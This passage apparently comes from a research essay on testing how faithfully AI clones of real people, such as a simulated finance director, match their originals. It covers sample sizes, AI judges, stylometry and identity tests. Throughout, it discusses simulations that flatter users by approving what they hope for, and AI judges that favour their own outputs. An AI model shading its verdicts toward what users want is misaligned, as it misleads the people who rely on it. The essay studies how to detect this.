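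The colleague's profile matters because, as Wang and colleagues note, shuffling the simulated answers among the people they stand for would leave the averages unchanged. A study of several originals should therefore score every simulation against every original. If the simulations are no closer to their own originals than to the others, they may represent the group well but don't capture the individuals in it.

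A close colleague could also answer as the director, like the human impersonator in the three-party games. This human control would show how well someone who knows him can predict his answers.

Acquaintances can judge whether a simulation captures a person's manner, provided they don't know which replies are real or which side the user took. Closeness alone doesn't make their judgments reliable. In the all-human games run by Wellyanto and colleagues, the closest of the ten groups never identified the right person, while the two next closest always did. Close friends are also better at impersonating each other. The judges in these games rarely considered the person's values or preferences, so it is better to ask acquaintances "Would he have approved this?" than "Is this him?" While the person is alive, researchers can check the acquaintances' answers against his.

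### How many answers the test needs

For a rough calculation, treat each judgment as an independent yes or no, with $n$ judgments in each of the four combinations of judge and user opinion. The standard error of the following gap is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{O_f(1-O_f) + O_a(1-O_a) + S_f(1-S_f) + S_a(1-S_a)}{n}}$$

A test at the usual 5% threshold detects a true gap 80% of the time if the gap is 2.8 times this error. At the approval rates in the example, a 10-point gap requires about 625 judgments per combination, or 2,500 in all. The simulation's answers cost very little, so researchers can run it until its own random error is negligible. The original then has to supply these numbers:

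| What the test should detect | Judgments needed from the original |
|---|---|
| A 35-point following gap | about 50 |
| A 10-point level gap | about 160 |
| A 10-point following gap | about 620 |
| A 10-point change in the following gap between two sessions | about 2,500 |

For the 1,777 conversations in Huang's main comparison, the formula predicts a margin of about 5 points either way, close to the published margin of about 4.5.

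No finance director will judge 620 plans for a study. Sixteen people could judge about 40 each, but that is enough only if all their simulations have the same following gap. If the true gaps vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the study needs about 34 people. It would then measure the average gap but give little information about any one simulation. A company checking its own clone can realistically look only for a large gap, although ratings on a scale would provide more information than yes-or-no judgments.

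A developer could also use the original's answers to set the strength of contrastive calibration.

### AI judges

Many studies of role-play use a language model to score replies because it is cheap enough to run on thousands of them. *PersonaArena* (Shi, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most careful examples. Three models score each performance on eight scales, and a fourth settles serious disagreements. But two of the three judges, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-small3.2, were also among the models being scored. The judges also compare each performance with a written profile, not with a real person.

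Evidence on how well such judges work is mixed. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed AI judges short exchanges from novels, scripts and videos and asked them to pick the speaker from a few candidates. The best judge was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Current judges probably do better on ordinary dialogue, because the study used 2025 judges and kept only exchanges that one strong model found hard. But the judges tended to go by speaking style, and a judge with that habit would accept "Fine. Sign the lease" as the director's because it is curt.

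In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.1's role-play scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that their judge came within one point of a human's score 94% of the time on a five-point scale, though it gave exactly the same score only 64% of the time. Random scores would fall within one point about half the time. Both studies compared the judge with readers who had a description of the character, which is a lower standard than comparing it with people who have worked for the person being simulated.

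Using several judges reduces some errors, because the result depends partly on which judge is chosen. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a judge repeated its own verdict 86% of the time but matched a different judge's only 76% of the time. A panel can't remove a bias that all its members share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour matched the model's description of itself in a way that human ratings did not. If the same happens when models play roles, every judge on a panel might rate a simulated director as severe because he calls himself impossible to please, even if he approves most budgets.

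Authorship labels also affect judges' scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges gave scores of about 5.1 to work labelled as their own and 4.6 to work labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Judges should therefore see replies without any indication of who or what wrote them.

An AI judge that misses disagreements can also hide a gap between the director and the simulation. Huang's judge caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a public set. If a judge caught 45% of refusals from both the director and the simulation, a true 10-point difference in refusals would appear as 4.5 points. If it caught his blunt refusals but missed the simulation's polite ones, its scores would show a gap where there was none. The simplest protection is to have both finish with a plain "approve" or "reject". The judge then has to score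 only the manner of each response, and researchers can compare a few hundred of its scores with those of people who know the director.

### Self-ratings and stylometry

For some purposes, researchers can measure faithfulness by asking the person being simulated whether the simulation is a good likeness. Participants in *CyberSelf* (2026), a virtual-reality system for emotional support, rated the similarity of their cloned voices at 4.08 out of 5 on average. People can judge a cloned voice because they have heard recordings of themselves, but they have much less chance to observe how readily they give in to an eager colleague.

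People may not want an accurate copy of themselves either. In *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026), several participants preferred an "elevated version of myself" to an exact replica. *AI Twin* (2026) describes clones for practising English that deliberately present a "better me". A director who approves a simulation of himself may be approving one that is more patient than he is. His own judgments of the plans are better evidence of the simulation's accuracy than his opinion of it, because he makes them without knowing which answers would make the simulation look good.

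Stylometry, which measures writing habits such as word choice and punctuation, can test a likeness without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from samples of their writing. Software converted each text into a list of numbers and measured the distance between texts. On average, two reviews were 0.197 apart if the same person wrote both and 0.371 apart if different people did. A cutoff of 0.265 best separated the two groups, and an imitation passed if its distance from the reviewer's own writing was below that.

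Most of the models did poorly at this. Gemini 3 Pro scored best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human reviewers repeat themselves. A simulation can therefore score well on style by copying the person's own text. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) combined several authorship tests, style measures and an AI-text detector, partly because no single number captures a personal style.

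A style score can't show whether the director would approve the lease, but it can help rule out that the following gap is growing because the simulation has lost the role. The threshold method could also work for judgments. Researchers would measure how much one person's verdicts differ between two sessions and how much verdicts differ between people. They would then find the distance that best separates the two and check which side of it the simulation falls on.

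### The Situated Identity Test

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) checks whether an AI character's answers fit one particular life. It uses invented pairs of people with identical public profiles but different pasts. For example, two software engineers called Mara are both 30 and from Montana, but one has lived in Kyoto and the other has never visited Asia. If a user asks where Mara found the best matcha when she lived in Japan, only the Mara who lived in Kyoto should name a tea shop.

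He and Yu prove that a system given only the shared profile can't be right about both Maras. It produces the same spread of answers for each, and an answer that is right for one is wrong for the other, so its average accuracy over the pair is at most 50%. If $m$ people share a profile, the limit is $1/m$. The argument also applies to temperament. Two finance directors of the same age with similar careers may differ in how easily they back down, and a persona prompt that leaves this out can't be right about both.

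The evidence from actual models is still limited. The full test is planned to have about 10,000 questions, but the pilot had two pairs of lives and 22 questions. On the questions that separated the lives, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 never gave the right person's answer from a profile alone. With access to the person's history, they did so 87.5% to 100% of the time. The planned human check of the scoring has not taken place.

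The test covers biography rather than praise or approval, although some questions press the character to accept a false claim about its past. The system records what a user asserts about the character as the user's claim rather than as fact, which would help prevent drift. Without this rule, an analyst who kept telling the simulated director that he had always liked Lisbon could get that opinion stored in his memory as fact.

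### Whether a decision survives the writing

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured something narrower in *Stance Drift*. They gave a model one of five positions on a proposition, from strong agreement to strong disagreement, and had it write an argument. A separate call to the same model then inferred the position from the text. The stance preservation rate is the average probability that the inferred position matches the assigned one. With standard prompts, none of nine models exceeded 0.7, and random guessing would score 0.2. "Drift" in the paper's title refers to this loss between writing and reading, not to a change over time.

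Most of the models erred mainly by exaggerating. GPT-5.4 preserved strong agreement 99.6% of the time but mild agreement only 14.7% of the time. A simulation that first predicts the director's decision and then writes a reply in his voice could similarly turn a mild "no" into a furious one, or a mild "yes" into an enthusiastic one.

Part of the loss came from the model that read the arguments. On one proposition, individual human readers agreed with the human majority 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 agreed with it only 47% of the time. This is another reason to collect plain verdicts.

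The experiment had no real person to imitate and no user with a view, but researchers could easily add a user. They could give the model a decision to refuse, tell it that the reader hopes for approval, and have people judge whether the text still conveys the refusal. This would show how much flattery the model adds when writing up a decision that is already fixed.

### Originals who are hard to test

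A dead father can't give fresh answers or take part in a repeat session, so the best substitute may be letters in which he replied to someone who wanted his approval. Researchers could withhold his replies from the simulation, have it answer the same letters, and compare the verdicts. This would give a rough estimate of the level gap, but a less reliable one of the following gap, because what his correspondents hoped to hear wasn't randomly assigned. For example, his children may have asked for his blessing only when they had a good plan. The method is worth trying first on living people who have kept their letters, since their fresh answers could show how far off it is.

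Relatives can help assess the person's manner. They should give their judgments separately and before they use the simulation, because using it may soften their memories. Someone who plans to leave a simulation behind could make faithfulness easier to measure by answering a set of test questions now and leaving the answers with somebody other than the company that will build it.

Public figures have the opposite problem, which is too much material of the wrong kind. Gupta and Ishihara note that well-known people may be easier for models to imitate because so much of their text is available. But that text is mostly speeches and interviews, where a chief executive has reasons to be agreeable that he doesn't have in a budget meeting. A simulation that predicts his next interview perfectly could still be much kinder to his staff than he is, so the test has to take place in the setting where people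 will use the simulation.

Faithfulness would be fairly simple to measure for Dara AI, the clone of Dara Khosrowshahi that Uber's teams practise on. Uber could measure a level gap by logging the clone's verdict on the final version of each deck, and then Khosrowshahi's, over a few dozen meetings. Measuring a following gap would take one more step, such as having some teams present another team's work, because teams always favour their own decks.

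People change their minds, so a test of faithfulness has to specify which version of the person the simulation should match. He and Yu date every question and count an answer as wrong if it presents an old belief as current or a current belief as old. A simulation of the finance director needs a date too. If he has warmed to foreign offices since he wrote the emails it draws on, the simulation will seem too harsh today, although it may be accurate for 2022.

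How the director changes his mind also matters. According to *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), researchers have assessed the fidelity of simulated people mainly on fixed opinions, and it is less clear whether simulations also match how people revise a view after an argument. The proposed test could measure this by adding a good reason to some of the user's messages and only insistence to others. Suppose the offer of a cheaper lease raises the director's approval by 20 points and "Are you sure?" raises it by 2. If each raises the simulation's approval by 20, the simulation matches his response to a good reason but overstates his response to insistence, and an analyst who practised on it would wrongly learn that she can persuade him by asking again.
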